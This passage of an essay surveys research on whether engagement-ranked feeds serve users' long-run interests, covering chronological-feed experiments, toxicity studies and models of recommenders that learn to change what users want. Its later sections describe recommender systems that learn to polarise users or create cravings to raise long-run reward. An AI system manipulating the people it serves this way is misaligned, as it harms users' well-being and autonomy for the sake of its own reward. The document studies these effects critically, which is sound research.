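Measuring well-being directly resolves the teenager's case. The feed did him good if lifting weights brings him friends and better health, wherever his interest came from, but it did him harm if lifting leads to steroids and disgust at his own body, even if he would defend every clip. The viewer has lost sleep, which counts against her videos. Whatever the man thinks of his posts, they are bad for him if they leave him angry all evening or lose him friends.

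Well-being can mean how people feel, how satisfied they are with their lives, or whether they have things like health and friendship, and these can conflict. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* lists entertainment under well-being, along with physical and mental health, so the viewer's night serves one part of well-being and harms another. In later work, Bernheim argues that measuring well-being directly and inferring it from choices both raise serious conceptual difficulties.

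A platform would also have to know what would have happened without the recommendation. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) builds this comparison into a framework for recommending outings. Suppose a restaurant across town offers enjoyment worth 10 but the trip reduces that by 6, while a café round the corner offers 7 and the trip reduces that by 1. The restaurant leaves the user 4 better off than staying at home, so it passes the framework's test of positive benefit. It also leaves the user 2 worse off than the café would, which the test of regret detects. Similarly, the viewer can enjoy a video that is bad for her because it displaces sleep worth more. Uğurel and Yabe tested their rules only in a simulation, because nobody can observe what a real user would have experienced without the recommendation. Experiments can estimate the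 average difference between groups, but not the difference for one person.

### The paternalism objection

The man who enjoys hostile posts illustrates the main objection to overriding users' behaviour. He chooses the posts, says he likes them and stands by that on reflection, so a platform that hides them for his own good puts its idea of a good life above his. Designers who prize productivity may be especially quick to treat idle fun as a defect. A company that claims to know its users' true interests can also use that claim to excuse whatever suits it.

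One reply is that ranking by behaviour also means choosing a standard. An engineer has to decide whether a like, an angry reply or a return visit shows what someone wants, and how much each should count. The dog photo and the election post swapped places when one weight changed, though both rankings were based on users' behaviour. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* notes that any recommender that learns from many users combines their preferences by some mechanical rule, and that theories of collective choice don't excuse designers from the value judgements behind that rule. Users' behaviour also depends on what the feed offers, so the platform influences the evidence it uses to rank posts.

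The reply shows that no ranking is neutral, but not that all rankings are equally intrusive. If a platform stops the videos at midnight because the viewer asked for that at 6 p.m., it is enforcing her own wish. If it hides the man's posts to improve his well-being, it overrides every wish he has. Edelman describes a similar middle position in a separate essay, that people do know best but their revealed preferences aren't conclusive evidence of what they value.

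The question is harder when a platform can infer that a user has an eating disorder, and research indicates that dieting videos are bad for people with that condition. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* asks whether it would be reasonable, or even obligatory, to thwart the user's expressed intention to watch them. Answering yes doesn't commit us to letting the platform improve the man's political reading, because the illness gives a specific reason to doubt the user's judgement about dieting, and there is no such reason to doubt the man's judgement about what he reads.

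### Differences between users, and people who are not users

A list of good and bad content can't replace a standard, because the same content affects people differently. Videos that keep one person from getting enough sleep may do no harm to a nurse who finishes work at 11 p.m., watches until 2 a.m. and sleeps until ten. Uğurel and Yabe point out more generally that people who behave alike may differ in welfare. This is a difficulty for software that learns about each person from others who behave like them.

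Averages can hide differences between users. If a change to the feed makes 90 users better off by 1 point and 10 users worse off by 5, the average rises by 0.4 even though one user in ten is much worse off. Deciding whether that is acceptable requires a judgement about fairness as well as an account of what is good for each user.

Effects on non-users are a separate question. The hostile posts may harm the people they ridicule, or political debate in general, and a platform may have good reason to rank them lower, but that reason concerns other people. If the platform said the change was for the man's benefit, it would be hiding a conflict between his interests and theirs, and he could fairly complain of paternalism. Surveys can also confuse these interests, since the same person may answer "Is this post good for you?" and "Should people see this post?" differently.

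### A minimal working standard

Judging whether a platform's business serves its users doesn't require settling all of this. A modest form of reflective preference is enough:

One feed serves a user's long-run interests better than another if the user would choose it when they know how each affects them and are not in the middle of scrolling.

The alternative may be having no feed at all. The standard is close to what the Knight-Georgetown Institute calls long-term user value, which it ties to users' "deliberative, forward-looking aspirations or preferences". It gives what a viewer wants at 6 p.m. priority over what she chooses at midnight. Her choices alone can't justify that priority, as Bernheim and Rangel argue. One reason for it is that the platform designs the conditions of the midnight choice and earns money from one of the outcomes, so letting that choice decide would give the platform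 influence over how its own feed is judged.

In practice, a platform can only estimate what users would choose. The Knight-Georgetown Institute says that evidence of engagement is not enough, and that predictions of long-term value must rest on wishes expressed by users or a representative sample of them. It treats widespread regret or loss of self-control as a sign that a design is failing, and suggests outside surveys as a check. But regret can mislead, as the steady discounter shows, so it is better treated as a warning than as proof. Measures of well-being are useful because they give users information they would want before choosing, such as whether people sleep better without the app.

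By this standard, a present-biased viewer is better off with a feed that stops earlier, and the man is better off with his current feed. The standard doesn't settle how much users must know, how long after scrolling to ask them, or how to weigh one user's gain against another's loss. It also doesn't settle which of the teenager's answers counts, since he would choose the bodybuilding clips today but might have turned them down a year ago.

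## When engagement tracks what users want, and when it does not

No platform can ask all its users to make such a considered choice, so most use engagement as a stand-in. The best evidence for doing so comes from experiments that switch ranking off and show people the newest posts first. People use the unranked feed a good deal less than the ranked one, when they should use both about equally if predicted engagement were no guide to what they want.

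### Feeds without ranking

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. Cunningham and colleagues report that time spent fell by an average of 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram. The volunteers were unusually heavy users. Those who kept the ranked feed spent 73 per cent more time than the average American user, and those with the chronological feed still spent 37 per cent more, according to the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023).

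Twitter ran a much longer experiment, keeping about 1 per cent of users on a chronological timeline after it introduced ranking in 2016. Years later, these users were seeing roughly 38 per cent fewer posts a day than other users, a difference that lasted too long for novelty to explain.

In *Ranking by Engagement*, Cunningham (2023) estimates that ranking typically raises the long-run number of daily users by 1 to 9 per cent and time spent by 10 to 99 per cent. The increase in daily users is smaller, but it is better evidence that users benefit. People decide to open an app before they start scrolling, so returning to it is closer to a considered choice than watching one more video, though it may still be mostly habit.

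These experiments don't isolate the effect of engagement. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the ranked feeds used many signals besides predicted engagement, and that most of the "chronological" feeds kept some quality filters and rules for variety. The experiments also measured effects on viewers but not on the people who write the posts. And a chronological feed is easy to improve on, because a news outlet that publishes all day can bury a friend's wedding photos under forty posts. The results show that ranked feeds give people more of what they want than chronological feeds do, but there is still plenty of room for a feed that people would value more.

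Ranking improves some parts of the feed and worsens others. On Facebook, the chronological feed raised the amount of content from untrustworthy sources, normally 2.6 per cent of the feed, by 68.8 per cent, but it cut uvcivil posts, normally 3.2 per cent, by 43 per cent. On Twitter, Bandy and Lazovich (2023), in *Exposure to Marginally Abusive Content on Twitter*, found that ranked timelines had a slightly lower rate of marginally abusive content but a higher total, because people saw more posts. Cunningham and colleagues put the rate about 8 per cent higher on the chronological timeline than on the ranked one. Even at that higher rate, someone who sees 62 posts on a chronological timeline for every 100 on a ranked one sees about a third fewer abusive posts a day (0.62 × 1.08 = 0.67).

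### What a click can't show

People click before they know what they will get. Cunningham compares this to buying apples by their looks alone, which would fill shops with attractive but tasteless fruit. The problem is small for jokes and photographs, which people can judge on sight, but serious for factual claims.

He sketches a model in which it arises even though readers are perfectly sensible. Honest publishers' articles are worth what their headlines promise, and dishonest publishers' articles are worth nothing. Dishonest publishers can promise anything, so they copy whatever draws the most clicks, until readers are so wary that none of the promises they copy draws more clicks than another. A headline that promises a value s above κ is then true with probability κ/s, where κ is the level below which lying isn't worthwhile. If κ is 2, all headlines that promise less than 2 are true, but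 only half of those that promise 4 and a fifth of those that promise 10 are. The expected gain from clicking is 2 for both of these larger promises (4 × ½ and 10 × ⅕), so readers click on them equally often. A platform that looked only at clicks would see no difference between them, though its readers would be better off if it removed the false ones.

Platforms have responded by giving more weight to what people do after the click. In 2012 YouTube began to count watch time as well as clicks. It reported that clicks fell at first but more users kept coming back in the long run. Platform staff at a workshop held by Cunningham and colleagues thought the actions that matter most for retention are those that take time or effort, such as writing a long comment or following an author. But watching for longer is a good sign only if people stop when they have had enough.

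### A platform that wants only to please its users

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, consider users who keep consuming when they would rather stop. The platform in their model aims only to maximize its users' welfare, and it fails only because it treats behaviour as evidence of preference. They compare it to a party host who refills an empty bowl of potato chips when the guest who emptied it was hoping that someone would take it away. Refilling the bowl would have served the guest well if it had held salad.

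The model divides each user into two decision-makers. An impulsive self reacts to the item on the screen. A forward-looking self decides whether to open the app in the first place, and the model counts only this self's gains and losses as the user's utility. Four quantities describe the user's situation:

- v is the average value of an item while the user still wants more.
- W is what the user gives up by viewing an item instead of doing something else.
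- q is the probability, after each item, that the forward-looking self still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item tempts the impulsive self to go on to the next one. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A session has two phases. The first lasts as long as the forward-looking self wants more, and its expected length is L. The user views one item and then, with probability q, is in the same position as at the start, so L = 1 + qL and L = 1/(1 − q). Each item brings a net gain of v − W.

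In the second phase the user has had enough, but can leave only when an item fails to tempt them. Call the expected number of extra items M. With probability p the user views one more and is then in the same position again, so M = p(1 + M), which gives M = p/(1 − p). These items add no value, and each costs W. Adding up the two phases gives:

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

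The forward-looking self knows roughly how visits turn out, and stays away if net utility would be negative. Let W = 1 and v = 1.5:

| Feed | p | q | Session length | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 2.5 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 1.5 |
| As moreish as the user will bear | 0.714 | 0.8 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Slightly more moreish still | 0.72 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Holds the user's interest for longer | 0 | 0.867 | 7.5 | 3.75 |

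The platform can reach a session length of 7.5 from the starting point in two ways. It can make the feed harder to leave, which takes away all the user's benefit, or it can offer things the user wants to see more of, which raises the benefit by half. A platform that measures only session length therefore can't tell whether the user is better or worse off.

The fourth row of the table shows how such a platform can lose a user without warning. As the platform raises p, sessions keep getting longer and every experiment looks like a success, until the user deletes the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p varies, the value that produces the longest sessions always leaves the user with a net utility of exactly zero, because session length keeps rising until the user quits. Return visits are more informative than session length because the forward-looking self decides whether to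 return. But in this model they show only that utility isn't negative, since the user returns just as readily when a session is worth 0.01 as when it is worth 2.5.

What tempts people is often also what they enjoy, so moreishness isn't always bad. Suppose an item's value rises with p, so that v = 1.5 + 0.8p, with W and q as before. Utility then climbs from 2.5 to a peak of 3.5 at p = 0.5, while sessions lengthen from 5 items to 6. After that, sessions keep lengthening, to almost 11 items at p = 0.856, but utility falls to zero. Up to the peak, a platform that raised engagement would be doing what its users wanted. Utility also rises and then falls in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's account of proxies, although here the platform's goal leaves nothing out.

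Changing a platform's owner would not be enough to align its feed with users' long-run interests. Kleinberg and colleagues note that even an altruistic outsider who reordered the feed through a browser add-on would have to favour whatever people engage with if the add-on could record only their behaviour. The effect of features such as autoplay also depends on the content, just as automatically refilling a bowl has different effects when it holds chips than when it holds salad.

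The model isn't based on data, so it doesn't show how large p is on any real platform. It leaves out the effect of past use on later appetite, which was the core of Becker and Murphy's theory. It also assumes that the forward-looking self's preferences are the ones that count. Anyone who trusts the late-night viewer's choice at midnight over her choice at 6 p.m. will regard some of the second phase as a benefit.

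### Separating temptation from value

To distinguish chips from salad, a platform needs a second kind of data. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, propose to use ratings. In their model each item has an enrichment, the value a person gets from it, and a temptation, its immediate pull, and both differ from person to person. People choose the option with the highest choice score, and they rate what they have consumed according to a feedback score:

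choice score = λ_C × enrichment + (1 − λ_C) × temptation

feedback score = λ_F × enrichment + (1 − λ_F) × temptation

The weights λ_C and λ_F lie between 0 and 1. The method's key assumption is that λ_F is larger than λ_C for everyone, which means that people give enrichment more weight when they rate something than when they choose it. If the two scores are on the same scale, subtracting one from the other shows why this matters:

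feedback score − choice score = (λ_F − λ_C) × (enrichment − temptation)

An item that people rate more highly than their choices would predict is more enriching than tempting, and an item that they choose eagerly but rate poorly is the reverse. If the two weights were equal, the difference would always be zero and ratings would add nothing. Here are some invented values, with λ_C = 0.4 and λ_F = 0.8:

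| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Feedback score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 4.4 | 6.8 |
| Good drama | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Reality show | 3 | 8 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Scrolling on another app | 1 | 7 | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| Studying for an exam | 9 | 1 | 4.2 | 7.4 |

If the viewer's alternative is another app, they will ignore the documentary (4.4 against 4.6) and end up scrolling, with an enrichment of 1. If the platform recommends the drama instead, the viewer chooses it over the app and gets an enrichment of 5. But if the platform offers the reality show alongside the drama, the viewer picks the reality show and gets only 3. One co-author rented *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight.

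The best recommendation therefore depends on what else the person might do. If the alternative is studying, even the documentary leaves them worse off (8 instead of 9), so the platform should recommend nothing. Anwar and colleagues prove that a platform that knows all these quantities except which alternative is currently available does best by choosing in each round whatever adds the most expected enrichment, allowing for the chance that the viewer will pick something else.

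A real platform has to estimate all of this. The method outperformed alternatives that ignore temptation, both in simulations and on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, but neither test showed its recommendations to viewers and checked whether they were glad to have them. The assumption about ratings is plausible because rating something takes some thought. It may fail for people who give documentaries five stars because they want to be the kind of person who enjoys them, since the method would count that wish as enrichment.

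### An audit of Twitter

The temptation model suits YouTube and Netflix, where people pick one thing from a menu. On X or Instagram, people have consumed a post almost as soon as it appears, so there is less choice to analyse. Researchers can still ask people about each post, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) did with 806 US Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*.

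Each participant installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their ranked timeline while an overlay hid them. The researchers also retrieved the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. Comparing the two sets holds constant whom a person follows. If someone follows angry people, both sets will contain angry tweets, and only the difference between the sets reflects the ranking.

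The main differences, in standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely the answers vary), were as follows:

| Outcome | Ranked timeline compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
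| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader's opinion of their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

The last two rows are the most relevant to whether engagement is a good proxy for what users want. Ranking by engagement served users' stated preferences slightly better than chronological order across all tweets, but worse for political tweets. Engagement was therefore a weak guide in general and a misleading one in politics, where it favoured angry posts that people said they would rather not see.

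The small overall gain can be consistent with the 38 per cent difference in posts viewed. If each post is only a little better, people may sensibly look at many more of them. But the same figures could also arise if the ranked timeline were mostly just harder to stop reading. The audit doesn't show which explanation is right, because its questions covered individual tweets and not whole sessions.

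Milli and colleagues found that readers of Twitter's ranked timeline reported feeling happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. They had expected the happiness to rise and the other three emotions to fall, because Twitter tested its rankings for retention and they reasoned that people return to what makes them feel good, but this testing had evidently not removed the anger.

The researchers also built each person an alternative timeline of the ten tweets they most wanted to see, out of the twenty or so they had judged. This timeline was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the ranked one. But nearly all of the improvement came from dropping tweets by the reader's political opponents and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the ranked timeline. Ranking by what people say they want may therefore surround them with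 opinions they already hold. This problem largely went away when the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility.

This was a harsh test of stated preferences because there were so few tweets to choose from, and the engagement algorithm had picked half of them. People might welcome civil posts from the other side if any were available. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. Critics of automated audits often object that an algorithm may only be reflecting preferences it has learned from users. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) raises this objection in a reanalysis of the same data. Milli and colleagues can partly answer it because they worked with real accounts and asked the owners what they wanted.

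### Hiding toxic posts

If people engage with hostile posts but say they don't want them, hiding those posts should lower engagement and make people better off. Experiments support the first prediction but not the second.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, recruited 742 people to install a browser extension. For six weeks, the extension hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a random group of them. It treated text as toxic if software predicted that at least three in ten readers would find it rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. This removed about 7 per cent of what the group would have seen. An index of the group's engagement fell by 0.054 standard deviations. Their time on Facebook dropped by 9 per cent, and the number of advertisements they saw there dropped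 by 27 per cent. They spent more time on other sites, such as Reddit, and their own posts and comments on Facebook and Twitter became 25 to 30 per cent less toxic.

Cunningham thought an early version of these results looked odd, because hiding 7 per cent of the content seemed to reduce the amount people viewed on Facebook by 20 per cent. The later estimates of the effect on time spent are smaller, and their direction agrees with his own account that platforms often lose users when they demote offensive material. He adds that when platforms asked users about such material, many liked it more than the companies had hoped.

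Lower engagement doesn't show that the participants wanted the hidden posts back. Someone may hate a nasty post and still feel compelled to read the replies. To test this, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues showed posts to another 4,120 people. Those who saw more toxic ones were 18 per cent more likely to open the comments. The researchers then asked people how much they would need to be paid to read similar posts again. People appeared to want more for a hateful post than for a comparable neutral one, which suggests that the hateful post made them worse off even though it attracted their attention. Swearing without hatred made no such difference, and people found it more entertaining than the clean version.

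A second field experiment found, more troublingly, that people's mental health got worse when they saw less toxic content. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) used a similar extension on Facebook, X and Reddit, and measured anxiety and depression with standard clinical questionnaires. Over six weeks, the extension cut the toxic share of what people saw from 7.75 per cent to almost nothing, and their symptoms worsened by 0.15 standard deviations. Anxiety scores rose by 0.7 points on a 21-point scale and depression scores by about 1 point on a 27-point scale. Relative to the control group, the share of people with at least moderate symptoms of either condition rose by 12.1 percentage points, from about 31 per cent at the start.

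Hiding posts at random had no such effect, so the disappearance of posts does not in itself explain the harm. The researchers think the reason is loneliness, which rose by 0.34 SD among the participants for whom they could measure the change. Hostile posts are often part of a conversation among people the user knows or sides with, and a user who can't see them loses track of what those people are arguing about. The harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from friends and acquaintances, and close to zero for those who mainly used Reddit, where discussion centres on topics. These comparisons between kinds of user were not randomised, so they support the explanation without proving it.

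The main estimate should also be treated with some caution. It is based on 664 of the 1,394 people who enrolled, all of them desktop users, although dropout was similar in both groups. The extension also changed the feed for one person while everyone around them kept seeing and answering the hidden posts. If a platform demoted toxic posts for everybody, nobody would miss conversations in this way, and people might write fewer toxic posts, as they did in the earlier experiment. The effect on users could then be smaller, or even reversed.

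Even so, the experiment suggests that what people say about a post doesn't settle whether it is good for them. A user might say in Milli's survey that they don't want a hostile political tweet, linger over it anyway, and feel lonelier without it. Their stated preference would then conflict with both their engagement and their well-being. The experiment also makes it harder to explain why people who give up social media for a few weeks tend to feel slightly better, since toxic posts may not be what harms them, at least as readers.

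### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that tested the ranked feed as a whole in the summer of 2023, after Elon Musk had bought Twitter. The researchers paid 4,965 American users to stay on either the "For you" feed or the chronological one, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. About a quarter had been on the chronological feed beforehand. Since "For you" was the default, most of them had presumably chosen to avoid it.

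When the researchers moved users who had opted out of X's algorithmic feed back onto it, their engagement rose by 0.14 SD compared with those who were not moved. A platform could take this as proof that these users had been wrong about what they wanted, while a critic could say that people act differently in the moment than they choose to when they have time to think. The well-being data don't settle the matter, because switching feeds in either direction had no significant effect on well-being, though a positive or negative effect may have been too small to detect in seven weeks.

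Switching people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one also moved their opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction, by 0.12 SD. Of those who switched, 11.7 per cent ended up following at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching people the other way had no comparable effect, which Gauthier and colleagues attribute partly to people continuing to follow accounts they had followed under the algorithm. Milli and colleagues had warned of the same difficulty with their own baseline, since a chronological timeline contains only posts from accounts a person follows, and the ranking algorithm may have introduced the person to many of them.

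## Recommenders that change what their users want

Any recommender may change what people want, just as X's algorithm changed which accounts some people followed. This is more serious when training rewards the system for causing such changes.

Platforms have a good reason to move towards training recommenders on longer-term outcomes. A system trained only to get the next click will choose clickbait, even if users come to distrust the feed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) note in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid this. But a system that can learn to avoid losing users' trust over the next month can also learn to create cravings that bring them back.

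### How a longer horizon creates the incentive

Suppose the fourteen-year-old finishes half of the comedy clips he sees, whatever came before. He finishes only 30 per cent of bodybuilding clips at first, but each one he sees raises his chance of finishing the next by 10 percentage points, up to 80 per cent. The expected number of clips he finishes is then:

| Clips shown | All comedy | All bodybuilding |
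|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 14.5 |

A one-step system compares 50 per cent with 30 per cent and shows comedy. The next comparison is identical, so he never sees a bodybuilding clip. A system that uses reinforcement learning chooses each clip to maximise a sum that includes later rewards:

value = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward from the next clip, r₂ is the reward from the one after, and γ is how much each clip counts relative to the one before. If γ is below about 0.71, comedy has the higher value. Above that, the system recommends bodybuilding, even though the viewer leaves a few clips unfinished at the start, because the viewer is more engaged later. The system can do this without any concept of taste, as long as it has enough records of people who happened to see several bodybuilding clips in a row and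 then finished more of them.

Carroll and Foote's paper separates three effects of lengthening the horizon. The system can influence people in ways that take many steps, it has time to recover any reward it gives up early to influence someone, and long-term losses such as lost trust start to count. The first two effects make harmful influence more likely and the third makes it less likely, so no horizon is safe in general. The paper also proves a result for a simple case in which a person can have one of two sets of preferences and can't change back. If the system can earn a higher average reward after the change than it ever could before it, a long enough horizon always makes the change worthwhile for the system. The teenager meets this condition because 0.8 is more than 0.5.

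Optimizing for the short term also raises reasonable concerns. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue that training chatbots on immediate satisfaction misses slow harms such as lost skills and dependence. But they want developers to consider people's long-term well-being. A platform that optimizes for long-term engagement instead may work against that well-being.

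### Selection can undo short-sightedness

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows how even a short-sighted system can learn to change its users. Its starting example is a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can improve its score by predicting better, or by changing its audience so that clicks become easier to predict, either because readers' interests shift or because the less predictable readers leave. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" when a learner behaves as if the incentive did not exist, and "revealed" when the learner would come to act on it with enough training.

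They tested this with a simple game in which a learner chooses each round to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers its present reward by half a point and raises its next reward by one point. They set the learner to maximise only its present reward, so it should defect. With ordinary training, it nearly always did. They then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With this change, large populations often learned to cooperate. One likely reason is that learners that had cooperated earlier were receiving their extra point when they were compared, so selection favoured them even though each was set to maximise only its present reward.

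A similar pattern appeared in a simulated news service. The simulation assumed that seeing an article on a topic made readers more interested in that topic, and that readers came back more often if the top article interested them. With population-based training, predictions became accurate sooner, but readers' interests and the mix of readers also changed faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of a single type of reader. The additional change appeared only in systems with an accuracy above 60 per cent, so tests on weak recommenders may not reveal what stronger ones will do.

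Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy. They moved each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that another learner would get the benefit of any influence it had. This largely worked in the game but not in the news simulation.

Platform engineers make a similar selection when they compare versions of a feed over months and keep the one with the most returning users. Even if each version predicts only the next click, the one they keep may be the one that changed its users in the most profitable way. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) raises this possibility for short-sighted recommenders that are repeatedly retrained and tuned.

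### Polarise first, satisfy later

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, study systems that do look ahead. A recommendation can get a click directly, or it can change the user's opinions in a way that leads to clicks later. Designers intend only the first, and the paper calls a system's use of the second "user tampering". Under their proposed test, a system is tampering if its recommendations differ from those the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences.

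In their simulation, a recommender chooses 30 articles for a user, one after another, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The most left-wing of the five users starts with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance for each of the other sources. Showing partisan users the other side's articles makes them more likely to click on their own side's, up to a limit of 75 per cent. This rule greatly simplifies a finding that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

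With left-wing users, the trained system spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing their reactions to left-wing and centrist articles. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing articles, although they rarely clicked them. By the second half these users had moved further left, and the system showed them mostly left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The centrist user got centrist articles throughout, since no articles would have made that user more profitable.

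A crude policy that recommended at random for the first ten articles, then kept to the source that had done best, earned about as much reward as polarising users did. So a platform in this position could give up deliberate polarisation without losing much reward. But training produced a polarising policy every time Kasirzadeh and Evans repeated it, so a system can learn to tamper with its users' preferences even when tampering adds little reward.

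### Penalising changes in taste

To stop a recommender from changing what people want, a platform could record their preferences at the start and reward the system only for matching those, but someone who later took up politics for their own reasons would still get a feed suited to their old interests. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) try to penalise changes that the recommender causes while allowing others.

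The method uses records of what users saw and chose to train a model that predicts how their preferences would change under a recommender that hasn't been deployed yet. The designers then pick a baseline of "safe" shifts, meaning changes they are willing to trust. Finally, they estimate how much the items people would choose under the new recommender would be worth to them if they had the baseline preferences instead. If the items would be worth much less, that is a sign that the recommender has changed people's preferences to suit what it shows them.

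The researchers used two baselines. The first was the user's starting preferences. The second was the preferences the user would have developed with a feed of random items, as a rough substitute for having no recommender. The penalised system maximised a sum in which engagement and the two baseline values had equal weight. In a simulation, the results were:

| System | Engagement | Value by starting preferences | Value by random-feed preferences | Sum |
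|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Reinforcement learning with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, reinforcement learning produced the most engagement, but users' choices had slightly negative value when judged by their initial preferences. With the penalty, users' choices had positive value by all three standards. The higher sum isn't independent evidence that users gained, because the penalised system was designed to maximise it. The paper calls the loss of engagement slight, but engagement was 30 per cent lower than with unpenalised reinforcement learning and nearly 8 per cent lower than with the short-sighted system. A company that cared only about engagement would not adopt the penalty.

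The baseline is also open to dispute. If it is users' starting preferences, every change is suspect, including learning. A random feed allows some change, but it reflects whatever people upload, and nobody would choose to use it. In their 2023 paper, Carroll and colleagues ask whether the absence of a recommender should mean a random feed, a chronological one, a competitor's, or no platform at all. They also ask what to do if people would have become more polarised without the recommender. A penalty for departing from that outcome would treat the polarisation as safe.

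### The earlier self or the later self

Choosing a baseline raises a question left open by the teenager's case, whether to judge a feed by the preferences someone had before using it or after. Carroll, Foote and colleagues study this with the example of Bob. A system can either show him conspiracy videos or leave him alone. At first, Bob rates being shown one at −100. After seeing one, he becomes a believer and rates each further showing at +100. If the system stops showing them, he returns to his old views.

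Suppose that leaving Bob alone is worth 0 to him either way, and that the system plans for ten days. The paper compares eight rules for judging what it does:

| Preferences that count | Value of ten days of videos | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Those Bob has on each day | −100 + 9 × 100 = +800 | Shows them |
| Those he has at the end | +1,000 | Shows them |
| Those he had at the start | −1,000 | Leaves him alone |
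| Those he would have had without the system | −1,000 | Leaves him alone |
| Those he has on each day, but the system may not change them | Not allowed | Leaves him alone |
| Those he has on each day, looking one day ahead | −100 on the first day | Leaves him alone |
| Whichever set the designers think correct | −1,000 or +1,000 | Depends on the designers |
| All of them, and none may be worse off than without the system | −1,000 and +1,000 | Leaves him alone |

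A recommender that uses reinforcement learning to maximise engagement follows the first rule, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Under this rule, the videos produce a net gain from the third day.

The rules that protect Bob have bad results in other cases. If he starts out as a believer, the third rule keeps him one, and would pull him back if he began to have doubts. That rule can also make people miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would keep pushing him to write. The fourth rule never lets the system improve anyone's preferences beyond what would have happened anyway. Looking only one day ahead brings back clickbait. The fifth and eighth rules are the most cautious, and they often forbid the system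 from doing anything.

If the example used jazz instead of conspiracy videos, and a listener disliked it at first and then loved it, every number in the table would stay the same. Most people would feel that he loses something under the rules that leave him alone. Carroll and colleagues likewise conclude that the mathematical structure of a case may not be enough to show which preferences should count.

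One difference between the two cases is that a listener who dislikes jazz may still want to come to like it, whereas few people want to become conspiracy theorists. The model can't represent this kind of wish directly, because the preferences in it rank what the system does, not changes in the preferences themselves. But a platform can ask users about such wishes. The 2023 paper suggests asking people how much time they would want to spend on a service next month, and asking them after a change whether they approve of it.

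Together, the two questions extend the working standard to changes in taste. A change is in someone's long-run interest if they would accept it beforehand, knowing what it involves, and still endorse it afterwards when they are away from the feed. Learning to like jazz can pass this test even if the listener would reject each song at first, because he is judging the change as a whole. When the two answers conflict, the platform shouldn't rely on the later one alone, since its own feed helped to produce it. The teenager's present enthusiasm can't justify the clips by itself. The test may give no result in his case, because he may not have been able to imagine his later self well enough to give an informed answer beforehand.

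### Influence, manipulation and education

The same distinction matters for deciding when a recommender manipulates people. Imagine that a music service keeps subscribers for longer if they come to like jazz, and that its software has learned to act on this. One listener switches on a setting called "broaden my taste", which explains that the service will add unfamiliar music and why it benefits when listeners stay. Another listener gets the same songs in the same order without any explanation. Both end up loving jazz. Common definitions of manipulation give these verdicts:

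| The service manipulates a listener if it … | With the setting | Without explanation |
|---|---|---|
| changes their taste significantly | Yes | Yes |
| has an incentive to change their taste | Yes | Yes |
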